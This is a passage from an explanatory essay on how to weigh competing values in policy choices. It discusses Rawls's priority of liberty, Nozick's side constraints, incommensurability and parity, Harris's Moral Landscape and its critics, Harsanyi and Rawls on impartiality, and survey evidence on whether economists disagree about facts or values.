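John Rawls gave a more careful version of this priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties. His second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The first takes priority over the second. Rawls argued that people would choose these principles if they did not know their own place in society and wanted to protect themselves against the worst outcomes.

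The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that self-interested people would choose Rawls's rule that liberty takes priority over wealth. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* presents Hart's objection as a comparison of two worst outcomes. Without the rule, a society may give up political liberties for wealth, and the worst-off person is someone who misses those liberties and doesn't care about the money. With the rule, the worst-off person is someone poor who would gladly give up the vote for a higher standard of living. Hart argued that self-interested people who don't know which of the two they might become have no way to tell which is worse.

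Hart also objected that liberties conflict with one another. Rules of debate, for example, take away people's freedom to interrupt so that everyone can be heard. Defending such rules requires judging that an orderly discussion is worth more than the freedom to interrupt, so liberties still have to be weighed against each other.

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) accepted that both objections had exposed gaps in his account. He clarified that priority belongs only to a short list of liberties, not to liberty in general. The list consists of freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. He wanted to keep it short because adding to it would bring back the balancing problems that the priority rule was meant to avoid. He also distinguished regulating a liberty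 from restricting it. A government may make rules about who speaks when, but it may not ban people from arguing for a religious or political doctrine.

Within these limits, a government may not deny a group the vote on the ground that the group would block policies needed for economic growth, even if that growth would make the group richer. But this rule applies only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning that a society's culture, institutions and economy make it possible for people to exercise these liberties. Rawls thought that the United States met this condition, and that a country need not be especially rich to do so.

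This version avoids the problem with policy D, because a hundredth of a point of liberty matters only if a basic liberty is at stake. But it also means that we can't tell from liberty scores alone whether B must beat A. If A scores 4 because it bans opposition newspapers, no health score can justify choosing it. But if the low score comes from high taxes and strict building rules, A may violate no basic liberty, and then its health score counts. Much of what the Cato Institute's freedom ranking measures would lose its priority, since Rawls's list protects a right to hold personal property but not freedom from taxation. His rule does give a clear answer about the imaginary low-tax country that imprisons 10,000 Zoroastrians, because the country violates freedom of conscience and no tax cut can make up for that.

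Rawls answered Hart's objection about self-interest by basing the priority of the basic liberties instead on an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons, who need those liberties to develop two moral powers. *What Are Basic Liberties?* describes these powers as a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. This foundation is better, but openly liberal. A poor person who would rather have money than the vote may not share the ideal, and has not miscalculated. Choosing a priority rule is therefore a value judgement, just as choosing a weight is.

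Outcome statistics can help show whether a country's conditions are favourable enough for Rawls's rule to apply. Where the rule applies, they can help people choose among policies that all protect the basic liberties, but they can't justify taking a basic liberty away.

### Limits on what governments may do

A side constraint is a limit on what may be done to people that holds however much good breaking it would do. The term comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues that rights are side constraints, not goals. A government that treated rights as a goal would try to minimize the total number of violations, whereas one that treated them as constraints would commit none itself, even if others then committed more.

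Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks, and forcing 100,000 unwilling adults to take it would save 500 of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that a legitimate state does not use its power to protect people from harming themselves. He would therefore oppose forcing people to take the drug, even if it saved 1,000 of them instead of 500.

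Other facts would matter to Nozick, such as whether the patients consented and whether they were a danger to anyone else. If the disease were contagious, patients who refused treatment might infect others, which may violate those people's rights. His constraints forbid unprovoked force but leave room for self-defence, so they don't clearly protect a contagious patient who refuses treatment.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, can also object to forced treatment. They can count each violation of a right as a bad outcome in itself. Suppose that treating one person by force is as bad as losing r lives, where r is a small fraction. The scheme is then worthwhile only if

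500 > 100,000r

which means that r must be below 0.005. Anyone who thinks that forcing treatment on 200 people is worse than one death will reject the scheme without any need for side constraints.

But this reply doesn't work in every case. Suppose vigilantes are about to seize five healthy people and force the drug on them, and will stop only if a doctor forces it on one other healthy person. The total harm is 5r if she refuses and r if she agrees, so a consequentialist who counts only these harms has to tell her to agree. Giving rights more weight doesn't help, because it makes the five violations worse in the same proportion as the one. A simple liberty-first rule has the same problem, since one violation is a smaller loss of liberty than five. Only a constraint on what the doctor herself may do explains why she should refuse.

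Essential Scholars (2022) reports a similar case from Nozick, in which punishing one innocent person would stop a mob from violating the rights of many. In lecture notes from Pomona College, a sheriff can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. According to the notes, a utilitarian need not approve, because the execution's other effects might outweigh the ten lives. For example, mobs might learn that threats work, and people might stop trusting the courts. These are good reasons for real sheriffs to refuse. But if nobody would ever find out and no such effects would follow, the utilitarian has to say that the sheriff should execute the innocent person.

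Nozick's position also has an awkward consequence, because if violating a right is so terrible, it seems strange to allow five violations to avoid committing one. According to the Pomona College notes, however, this would be irrational only if rights came from a goal, such as minimizing the deaths of innocent people, and Nozick denies that they do.

He bases them instead on the fact that people are separate. Someone may reasonably put up with a painful operation because she will be healthier later. But when a government harms one person to help others, the person harmed doesn't get the benefit. Nozick concludes that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a utilitarian can agree that people are separate and still think it rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it. The entry adds that even if nobody has a duty to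 sacrifice herself for others, Nozick needs a further argument to show that others wrong her when they impose the sacrifice. In the vigilante case, each of the five is also a separate person with only one life, so separateness alone doesn't explain why the doctor should protect the one and not the five.

A more moderate view is that rights are strong but not absolute. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, Arneson (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". A right might hold when violating it would save 500 lives but give way when violating it would save a million. Nozick himself left open whether constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe. The moderate view is probably closer to what most people believe, but it requires someone to decide how many lives are enough. Estimates of lives saved become relevant again,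 though only when the numbers are very large.

How much a side constraint limits the use of outcome statistics depends on which rights it protects. Nozick thought the state may protect life, liberty, property and contracts but may not redistribute income. For him, Wyse and Meyer's estimate that the Medicaid expansion saved about 27,400 lives has no bearing on whether the government may tax people to pay for it. Someone who accepts constraints against religious persecution and forced treatment, but not against taxation, can use the same estimate to argue for the expansion.

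### Goods without a common scale

Two goods are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, so no common scale can rank them. Lexical priority is different because it still ranks one good above the other. Isaiah Berlin made the idea of incommensurability famous in his 1958 lecture on liberty. He held that people pursue many ultimate goals, which conflict, and that not all of them can be measured against one another. He therefore thought that even a wise and well-informed society would have to give up some genuine goods to get others.

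The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that having several basic values doesn't by itself make them incommensurable. Someone who values both health and liberty can easily prefer a policy that saves 10,000 lives but bans one type of firework. The choice is difficult when each option is much better in a different way.

*Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) traces the current debate to a test that the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in 1986. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not the other. Raz's example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

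Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Applied to policies A and B, it runs as follows:

1. Someone who knows all the scores judges that neither A nor B is better.
2. A small improvement turns A into A+, which scores 9.1 on health instead of 9. A+ is better than A, because it does better on health and just as well on everything else.
3. A+ is still not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B. So A and B are not equally good.

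A weighted sum can't produce this result. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for example, A and B both score 6.75, but A+ scores 6.80 and ranks above both. Any positive weight on health would break a tie in the same way, so someone who accepts all the steps has to reject every weighted sum that gives health a positive weight.

One objection is that either A or B really is better and people don't know which. That is often true of careers, since nobody knows in advance how one will go. It is less convincing here, because everyone already knows the scores. Anyone who makes this objection needs to explain what else people don't know.

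Another objection is that governments make such choices all the time, so they must be comparing the goods somehow. US agencies, for instance, put a dollar value on preventing a death, but that value shows only how the agencies decide. If a life and $10 million were exactly equal in value, $10,000,001 would be worth more than the life, and few people who use such figures believe that.

Raz adds that refusing to trade one good for another is different from ranking the first above the second. Offering people money to leave their husband or wife for a month would offend many of them. In his view, they need not believe that companionship is worth more than money, because refusing to treat the two as exchangeable is part of having such a relationship. Similarly, someone who objects to putting a price on life may not be claiming that its price is infinite.

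### On a par, or too vague to rank

The small-improvement argument rests on the assumption that if two things can be compared, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth possibility, which she calls being "on a par". In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem exactly equally creative, but it still makes sense to compare them.

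To show that artists as different as Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. The series starts with Michelangelo and ends with a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable to him. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so she works back up the series step by step and concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo too.

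The same argument applies to policies. If A's health score falls by a tenth of a point at a time, it reaches 5.9 after 31 steps. B is then better on every criterion, so the two are clearly comparable, and by Chang's reasoning they were comparable all along. Critics object that this resembles the well-known fallacy that because losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, he can lose any number of hairs, one at a time, without going bald.

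In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, John Broome argues that hard comparisons are a kind of vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases, and he thinks "better" does too. On his account, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a statement using it is definitely true only if it is true on all of them.

In the running example, each precise meaning of "better" could be a set of weights. Suppose the only acceptable sets are equal weights and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

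| Statement | With weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | With equal weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than C | True | True | Definitely true |
| A+ is better than A | True | True | Definitely true |
| A is better than B | True | False | Indeterminate |
| A+ is better than B | True | False | Indeterminate |

A+ is definitely better than A but not definitely better than B. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, yet A and B have an ordinary ranking under each set of weights.

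The table works like Sen's partial ranking, but Sen's rankings could belong to different people, while Broome's belong to one person using one vague word. Rabinowicz (2008) gives a third interpretation in *Value relations*. One option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either. If both sets of weights in the table are reasonable, A and B are on a par in his sense.

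Giving each policy a range of scores doesn't work if overlapping ranges mean that neither policy is better. Suppose A runs from 6.0 to 7.2 and B from 6.6 to 7.0, so that neither is better. A+ would then run from about 6.0 to 7.3, which overlaps with A's range even though A+ is plainly better than A. Chang (2005), in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that ranges of this kind can't represent parity.

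Chang's main objection to Broome is that people can resolve vagueness by drawing a line, but can't settle hard comparisons that way. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, they can simply decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if someone simply decides to call investment banking a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open. Chang thinks the same is true when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings, so the importance of careers can't be the only reason. Similarly, the United Nations settled how to calculate the Human Development Index by adopting a formula, but economists went on arguing about whether the formula was right.

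Broome's case for vagueness rests partly on what happens when people choose more than once. Suppose a government can have either A or B and chooses A. Later it can no longer have B but can switch to B−, which is like B except that it scores 5.9 on health instead of 6. If neither B nor B− is better or worse than A, both choices seem permissible. Yet a government that chooses A and then switches ends up with B− when it could have had B.

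On Broome's view, a country that chooses A over B and later switches from A to B− has definitely made a mistake. Under any acceptable set of weights, either B is better than A, in which case the first choice was wrong, or A is at least as good as B and therefore better than B−, in which case the second was wrong. It may be indeterminate which choice was the mistake. Chang answers that people can commit themselves to an option when they choose it, which gives them a new reason to stay with it. That may work for someone choosing a career, but it helps less when one party chooses A for a country and its successor switches to B−.

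None of these philosophers thinks that every choice is unreasonable when options are hard to compare. Boot (2017) notes that Raz regards incommensurability as widespread but believes people can still make justified choices. That fits Sen's conclusion that a government can reasonably adopt either A or B, but not C.

Better outcome data can still change the result. If a new study showed that B's health score was 2 instead of 6, A would score higher under both sets of weights, by 7.2 to 4.2 and by 6.0 to 5.7. If the study showed a score of 5.9, A and B would be as hard to compare as before. On any of these views, Ireland's tiny lead over Canada in the 2004 Human Development Index is weak evidence that people in Ireland were better off.

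## Whether some weights are correct

If one set of weights were correct, the question of whether policy A or policy B is better would have an answer, even if nobody could prove it yet. The American neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can in principle answer moral questions. Several of his sharpest critics agree with many of his practical conclusions, and at least one agrees that moral truths exist.

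### Harris's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Values concern the well-being of conscious creatures.
2. The well-being of conscious creatures depends on facts about brains and the rest of the world.
3. So science can, in principle, answer moral questions.

The words "in principle" matter because, as the philosopher Russell Blackford explains in his *Book review* (2010), Harris thinks a moral question can have a correct answer that nobody will ever discover, just as a beach has a correct number of grains of sand.

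Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, defends the first premise by asking readers to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone. He thinks anyone who denies that this would be bad isn't making sense. The philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees in *The Facts Fetish*, and finds it as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice.

But the example is not enough to prove the premise, because almost every moral view condemns universal agony, including views on which liberty or fairness matters for its own sake. Earp (2016), in *Science Cannot Determine Human Values*, objects that the first premise is a value judgement that Harris never derives from science, so Harris has not crossed Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

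The second premise is less controversial, but it doesn't guarantee a single scale. Even if a perfect brain scanner could measure everyone's pain, pleasure and sense of achievement, somebody would still have to decide how much pain an achievement is worth. Blackford suggests that "well-being" may be shorthand for several things people value, in which case two people who know all the facts could reasonably weight them differently.

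### Born's essay and the comparison with medicine

In 2013 Harris invited the public to refute his book in under 1,000 words. He offered $2,000 for the best essay and $20,000 if it changed his mind. More than 400 people entered, and Blackford, who judged the contest, chose an essay by Ryan Born, a former philosophy teacher. The essay appears in Harris, Blackford and Born's *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014).

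Born criticized Harris's comparison between morality and medicine. Medicine is a science even though no experiment shows that health is good, doctors can't define health precisely, and some people don't care about it. Harris argued that a science of morality could assume the value of well-being, just as medicine assumes the value of health. He added that all science assumes some values, such as respect for logic and evidence.

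Born replied that logic and evidence help scientists choose between theories without dictating the choice, whereas "maximise well-being" answers the main question of ethics before any research begins. He argued that the comparison with medicine also fails, because nobody can make sense of medicine without the aim of health, but people can and do study morality without assuming that well-being is the only basic good. A science of morality would have to work out which moral theory is correct, just as physicists work out which physical theory is correct.

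Harris (2014) disagreed in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, answering that no science can justify its own starting points, and that by "science" he meant any careful attempt to understand reality, including a plumber's search for a leak. He also denied that "should" adds anything to a description. On his account, "We should defend democracy from totalitarianism" is another way of saying that democracy is far better for human flourishing. He argued that rival theories implicitly rely on consequences, because nobody would call honesty a virtue if it caused only pain and chaos.

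Defining science broadly undermines much of what Born wanted. Earp points out that if science includes philosophy, the book's bold claim is one nobody ever denied. Translating "should" as "would maximise well-being" doesn't work either. Blackford imagines Alice, who knows that one action would maximise everyone's well-being but prefers another that would spare her own child considerable suffering. She can sensibly ask why she should choose the first. Under that translation, she would be asking whether the action that maximises well-being does so, which she already knows.

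The point about honesty is better, but it shows only that consequences matter, not that they are all that matters. Someone can think honesty is worth some unhappiness and still abandon it if it made everyone miserable. Nagel accuses Harris of a similar confusion about Rawls, who held that a just society need not maximise total welfare, which is very different from saying that justice could be bad for everybody.

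### What agreement on well-being leaves open

People who agree that only well-being matters still need to decide how much weight to give each part of it. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that it costs about $7,000 to prevent the death of a child under five by distributing malaria nets. To compare that with a programme that raises poor families' incomes, GiveWell has to assign what it calls moral weights to the two outcomes. Better data on nets could change the $7,000 estimate, but would not show how many families' higher incomes are worth one child's life.

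Harris discusses a similar problem in medicine. If training to jump higher always made athletes less flexible, doctors who treat basketball players might disagree with those who treat people who do yoga. He calls such differences very small deviations from a common standard of health that rules out smallpox. In politics, however, the parties mostly agree about harms as obvious as smallpox and argue about the deviations.

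He also accepts that his moral landscape may have many peaks, meaning different ways for people to flourish. Two people who want to move society towards different peaks may have disagreements that "simply can't be worked out". He expects such cases to be rare because human beings are so alike, and thinks one side is right in most moral disputes. That is plausible for his favourite example, the Taliban's treatment of women, but less so for A and B, each of which is much better than the other in some way.

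The comparison with medicine helps even less with how to weigh one person's interests against another's. A doctor usually treats one patient at a time, and the patient can decide which side effects are worth accepting. But if two patients need the same kidney, medical facts can show who would live longer with it, though not whether that matters more than who has waited longer.

Harris admits that collective well-being raises a difficult question, and he mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Suppose the best world is the one with the largest total well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so their world ranks higher. Ranking worlds by average well-being avoids this result, but then adding someone with a good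 life to a world of people with better lives makes that world rank lower.

Harris compares such puzzles to Zeno's paradoxes of motion, which don't make people doubt that they can walk across a room. Mathematicians resolved Zeno's paradoxes by showing how to sum an infinite series. In Parfit's problem the sums are easy, but people disagree about whether to judge outcomes by the total. Harris is surely right that universal misery is worse than universal happiness, but hardly any policies involve that choice.

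### Two voters who differ only on weights

Suppose two voters accept all the scores in the running example. One gives health a weight of 0.6 and prefers A, while the other weights all three criteria equally and prefers B. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them is mistaken.

| View | What a claim about the right weights does | Is one voter mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Describes a moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes, unless the moral facts leave both sets of weights open |
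| Expressivism | Expresses an attitude or a plan | Each can say that the other is, but neither has missed a fact that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are |
| Relativism | Says what follows from the standards of a person or society | No, if the voters have different standards and each applies them correctly |

Realism allows for correct weights but doesn't provide a way to find them. Nagel and Harris both believe in moral truth, but they disagree about whether people ought to maximise total welfare. Everyone knows what counting the grains of sand would involve, but there is no agreed equivalent for finding the correct weights. Realists usually start from judgements they are confident about, such as that slavery is wrong, and look for principles that fit them. This method can rule out a weight of zero on slaves' welfare, but few people are equally confident that health deserves a weight of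 0.6 rather than 0.5.

Nagel notes that even confident moral judgements may be poor guides to moral truth if evolution shaped them because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Harris replies that the same argument would undermine people's intuitions about logic and physics. That is a fair reply, although physicists can check their intuitions against experiments.

Expressivists hold that value judgements express attitudes. Stevenson's account of disagreement in attitude was an early version of this view. It does not follow from expressivism that all weights are equally good. That claim is itself a value judgement, and an expressivist who cares deeply about health will reject it. She can say that a government which gives health no weight is making a terrible mistake, and that it would still be a mistake if she stopped caring.

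Many expressivists go further and call such judgements true. In *Ethical Evidence*, Diggin notes that almost all philosophers who count as opponents of moral belief still accept that moral claims can be true or false in some minimal sense. In Diggin's rough summary of Allan Gibbard's version, a moral claim is true because certain ordinary facts hold and the person judging has certain plans. The two voters' plans differ, so they can still disagree after agreeing on every ordinary fact.

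For a relativist, each voter is right by their own standards, though either could still make a mistake, for example by misjudging what those standards imply. The main difficulty is that the voters no longer seem to disagree. "A is better by my standards" and "B is better by mine" can both be true when different people say them, just as "I'm hungry" and "I'm not" can. Yet the two voters are plainly arguing about what the government should do.

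Blackford rejects crude relativism, but also denies that moral claims bind people regardless of what they care about. He compares moral systems to refrigerators. People want similar things from a refrigerator, so their criteria aren't arbitrary, and a refrigerator that doesn't keep food cold is a bad one. But two sensible buyers can weigh size against running costs differently without either making a mistake. On this view, the voters might both be reasonable, but someone who preferred C to B would need to explain why.

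### Putnam on facts and values

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked an assumption behind much of this debate. Many philosophers and economists had held that any statement can be divided into a factual part, which evidence can support, and an evaluative part, which is beyond rational argument. Putnam's best-known counterexample is the word "cruel". A historian who calls an emperor cruel both describes and condemns him. Replacing "cruel" with "causing great pain" doesn't isolate the factual part, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused great pain but weren't usually cruel.

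Putnam also argued that scientists rely on values when they prefer a theory because it is simple or coherent. He accepted that people can often usefully distinguish facts from values, but denied that the distinction is sharp enough to put all values beyond reason. The philosopher Fabienne Peter, in *The blurred line between facts and values*, makes the related point about politics that economic theories involve a value judgement in their assumptions about what counts as rational behaviour.

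Moral claims can be evidence for factual ones. In Diggin's example, a girl complains that her brother cut a cake unfairly, and the adult who believes her infers that he cut it unevenly. The inference works because unfair cuts are usually uneven.

Putnam's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that nobody can reason about weights because they are value judgements, but it doesn't supply the weights. Two people can agree that a prison is cruel and still disagree about how much extra safety would justify keeping it open. The two voters have likewise already accepted any value judgements built into the liberty scores.

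### Are the weights consistent?

People can reject some weights without knowing which are correct. One test is whether someone applies the same weights in similar cases. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

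| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

In a 1997 paper for the NCPA, a think tank, Tengs compared two of these measures. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from emission controls to screening would add 192 years of life and, at those rates, lose about three days. Anyone who wants only to save years of life should support the move, whatever they think a year of life is worth.

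Tengs also calculated that 185 of the measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, and that the same money could have saved 1.23 million. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, pointed out that the government had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the calculation, so nobody was spending money on them that could be moved to save more lives. Tengs answered that, according to experts, companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life, and she seems right. Some of the variation also comes from the estimates themselves. For example, two analysts put the cost of banning the same kind of insulating foam at $11,000 and $220,000 per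 year of life saved.

Heinzerling also objects that the study left out some benefits of controlling toxic substances, such as preventing nonfatal illnesses and protecting wildlife. Someone who values those benefits can consistently pay more per year of life for pollution control than for medicine. A large difference in cost therefore shows inconsistency only if the measures are alike in everything else that matters to the person judging them. It is still hard to think of a benefit that would justify a ratio of 23,000 to one.

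Many different weights can also be consistent. A government can be consistent whether it pays up to $50,000 or up to $5 million for any year of life. If a hospital can save either one 35-year-old, who would live another 42 years, or four older patients, who would live another 10 years each, it could consistently choose the 35-year-old to save the most years of life or the older patients to save the most lives.

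| Rule | One younger patient | Four older patients | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count lives | 1 | 4 | Older patients |
| Count years of life | 42 | 40 | Younger patient |
| Count years, discounted at 5 percent a year | 17.4 | 30.9 | Older patients |

Tengs and colleagues used the third rule. According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs denied that counting years discriminates against the elderly, because five extra years count the same for anyone. Heinzerling replied that people with only five years left to gain are mostly old or sick. She added that Tengs could defend the rule as policy but should not present it as a scientific choice. She is right that the choice is not scientific, because all three rules can be applied consistently.

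### Would the weights survive full information?

Weights can also depend on false beliefs or on ignorance. A voter may give liberty little weight because he has never lived under censorship, or health little weight because he has never been seriously ill. If he would change his weights after learning what censorship or serious illness is like, he has a reason to distrust his current weights.

Harris relies heavily on this test. He predicts that if people could sample every possible human experience and remember it perfectly, they would reach similar judgements about what is best, but nobody can run that experiment. Stevenson doubted that shared knowledge would always lead to shared attitudes, and Harris allows that some differences might survive. He says these would be due to differences in people's brains, which it might be possible to change.

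Harris imagines a near-perfect society in which a few people still want to torture their neighbours. Scientists painlessly alter their brains so that they no longer do, and afterwards they recognise that they had been wrong. But their agreement is weak evidence that their judgement improved, because a different alteration could make everyone else approve of torture and think their earlier disapproval was wrong. Harris needs a standard independent of that agreement to say which alteration improved people's judgement. Learning a fact is different, because people can check independently whether it is true.

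### Harsanyi and Rawls on impartiality

A third test is whether someone would keep the same weights without knowing whom those weights favour. A slaveholder who gives slaves no weight would probably fail this test, since he might turn out to be a slave. In *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014), the biologist Jerry Coyne proposes adding such a test to Harris's scheme: people would choose moral rules before knowing whether they will be a billionaire, a factory worker or a poor farmer. He thinks this would make the scheme more objective.

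Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both used this idea, and they reached different rules. In work from the 1950s, Harsanyi imagined someone who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society. A rational person facing such a gamble would maximise expected utility, he argued, and so would choose the society with the highest average:

W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Here u₁ to uₙ measure how well each of the n people fares. Rawls's choosers don't know the odds, so they guard against the worst position. Once basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure, this leads to a rule for goods such as income that puts the worst-off group first:

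W = min(u₁, u₂, … , uₙ)

The three equal groups had prosperity scores of 10, 9 and 2 under B and 4 each under C. If nothing else matters, Harsanyi's rule favours B because its average score is higher (7 against 4), while Rawls's favours C because its worst-off group scores higher (4 against 2).

Harsanyi's rule averages utility, not income, so it can also favour the poor. If the scores are incomes valued by the income-weight formula used with Circular A-4, B has the higher average utility until ε reaches about 2.2, and C does above that. Rawls's rule is the limit as ε goes to infinity. Asking how much risk people would take for themselves makes the choice of ε an empirical question, but it assumes that the risk someone accepts for herself shows how to treat losses that fall on others.

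Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who always guarded against the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. Rawls could answer that pedestrians have some idea of the odds, while his choosers have none, they choose once for their whole lives, and the worst position might be intolerable. Harsanyi thought that people who know nothing about the odds should treat every position as equally likely. They therefore disagreed about what an impartial chooser knows and how cautious she should be, and being impartial doesn't settle either point. Coyne would have to specify both before using the proposal to choose between B and C.

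### Three children and a flute

Sen gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* in which impartial arguments conflict. Three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no other toys. Carla spent months making the flute, and the others tried to take it from her just as she finished. None of the children disputes these facts.

A utilitarian might give the flute to Anne, who would probably enjoy it most, though Bob's pleasure at having his first toy could be greater. An egalitarian would choose Bob, and a libertarian would choose Carla. Sen argues that each child has a serious argument that doesn't rest only on self-interest. An adult with no stake in the outcome might accept any of the three arguments.

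In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls offered a more general explanation, which he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex, and people who agree on which considerations are relevant may still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases. People's experiences also affect how they weigh values, so a nurse and a small-business owner may reach different views about A and B even if both are careful and sincere. Each side may have strong considerations of different kinds, and no society has room for every value.

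None of this rules out a correct answer. Historians can reasonably disagree about who ordered a murder even though only one account is true. A realist can therefore accept that the burdens of judgment explain why intelligent people miss the right weights. Nagel warns against confusing what is true with what everyone agrees on, and Harris thinks most indeterminacy comes from incomplete information and loosely defined terms.

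Bias may also explain some disagreement. People who own a lot may find Carla's argument stronger than people who own very little do. Self-interest probably affects political weights, and anyone who notices that her principles always benefit her should probably trust them less. But people also hold principles that cost them money. If a woman would give the flute to Carla even when her own child is Bob, self-interest is a poor explanation of her choice.

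## Whether people disagree about facts or about weights

Two voters who prefer different policies may disagree about what the policies do, how much the results matter, or both. Friedman expected most disputes over economic policy to be about what the policies do, and researchers have tested this on economists and ordinary voters.

### What divided economists in 1996

Economists suit the test well because they have read much of the same research and can put numbers on their beliefs. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities in the summer of 1996 for *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). They received replies from 65 labour economists, who study work and wages, and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending.

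Respondents marked how strongly they favoured or opposed six or seven proposals on a line scored from 0 to 100. They also gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. They then answered four more questions about values, including whether the government should redistribute more income and whether it should give more weight to equity or to efficiency.

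The economists disagreed widely about policy. Their support for a proposal followed their values more closely than their estimates of its effects, the opposite of what we would expect if Friedman was right. Among labour economists, the median correlation with a policy view was 0.53 for a values answer and 0.18 for an estimate. Among public economists, it was 0.35 and 0.13. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one answer accounts for in another, so among labour economists a typical values question accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in a policy view, and a typical estimate for about 3 percent. Counting only the estimates that economic theory connects to the proposal barely changed the results.

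Fuchs and colleagues then combined the four answers about values into one left-right score. They checked how much of the variation in views on each proposal the score could explain, both alone and together with the relevant estimates.

| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Let workers form a union by signing cards | 36% | 11% | 41% |
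| End a federal affirmative action programme | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Raise the petrol tax | 21% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Expand tax-deductible retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Pay for schools more from state than local funds | 11% | 24% | 27% |

The minimum wage was Friedman's own example, but it fit his claim worst. The median respondent thought that a 10 percent rise would reduce teenage employment by 1 percent, but at least a quarter expected no loss, and at least a quarter expected a loss of 3 percent or more. These estimates had little to do with who supported a rise. Fuchs and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that labour economists care more about how a minimum wage distributes income than about its effect on employment. They also mention a survey by Robert Whaples in which labour economists who expected bigger job losses were less supportive, although Whaples did not account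 for differences in values.

School finance fits Friedman's view better. Economists who expected state funding to raise test scores tended to support it, and this expectation explained about twice as much of the variation in support as values did. Perhaps nearly everyone wanted higher scores and had no other strong reason to prefer one source of funding. But there was little research on the effect at the time, and Fuchs and colleagues say it is unclear how respondents made their estimates. Some may have expected better scores because they already liked state funding.

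### Problems with the comparison

Some of the survey questions were ambiguous. Even the share of wealth that the richest 1 percent of households own depends on whether one counts pensions. If respondents had different quantities in mind, the link between their estimates and their policy views would look weaker than it is. Fuchs and colleagues checked this for one estimate, how much men's working hours respond to wages, and calculate that different readings of the question explain little of the spread in answers. Still, random error probably distorted the estimates more than the values score, because the job-loss estimate is a single answer, while the values score adds up four answers that mostly agree with one another, so their errors tend to cancel out.

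A more serious problem is that answers to the values questions may really express policy views. One of the four questions asked whether the federal government's role in redistributing income should be greater or smaller than it is now. Someone who thinks high taxes badly damage the economy might answer "smaller" even if she cares a great deal about the poor. Fuchs and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, partly because the values answers agreed with one another much more closely than the policy views did, but they admit they cannot easily test it.

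The survey contains a hint that the worry is justified. For a second question about redistribution, respondents had to assume that it would not distort anyone's incentives. Average support rose from 56 to 69 among labour economists and from 53 to 71 among public economists, so their first answers partly reflected beliefs about how redistribution affects incentives. Fuchs and colleagues add that views on redistribution may also depend on beliefs about its effects on crime, family stability or political harmony, which the survey did not cover.

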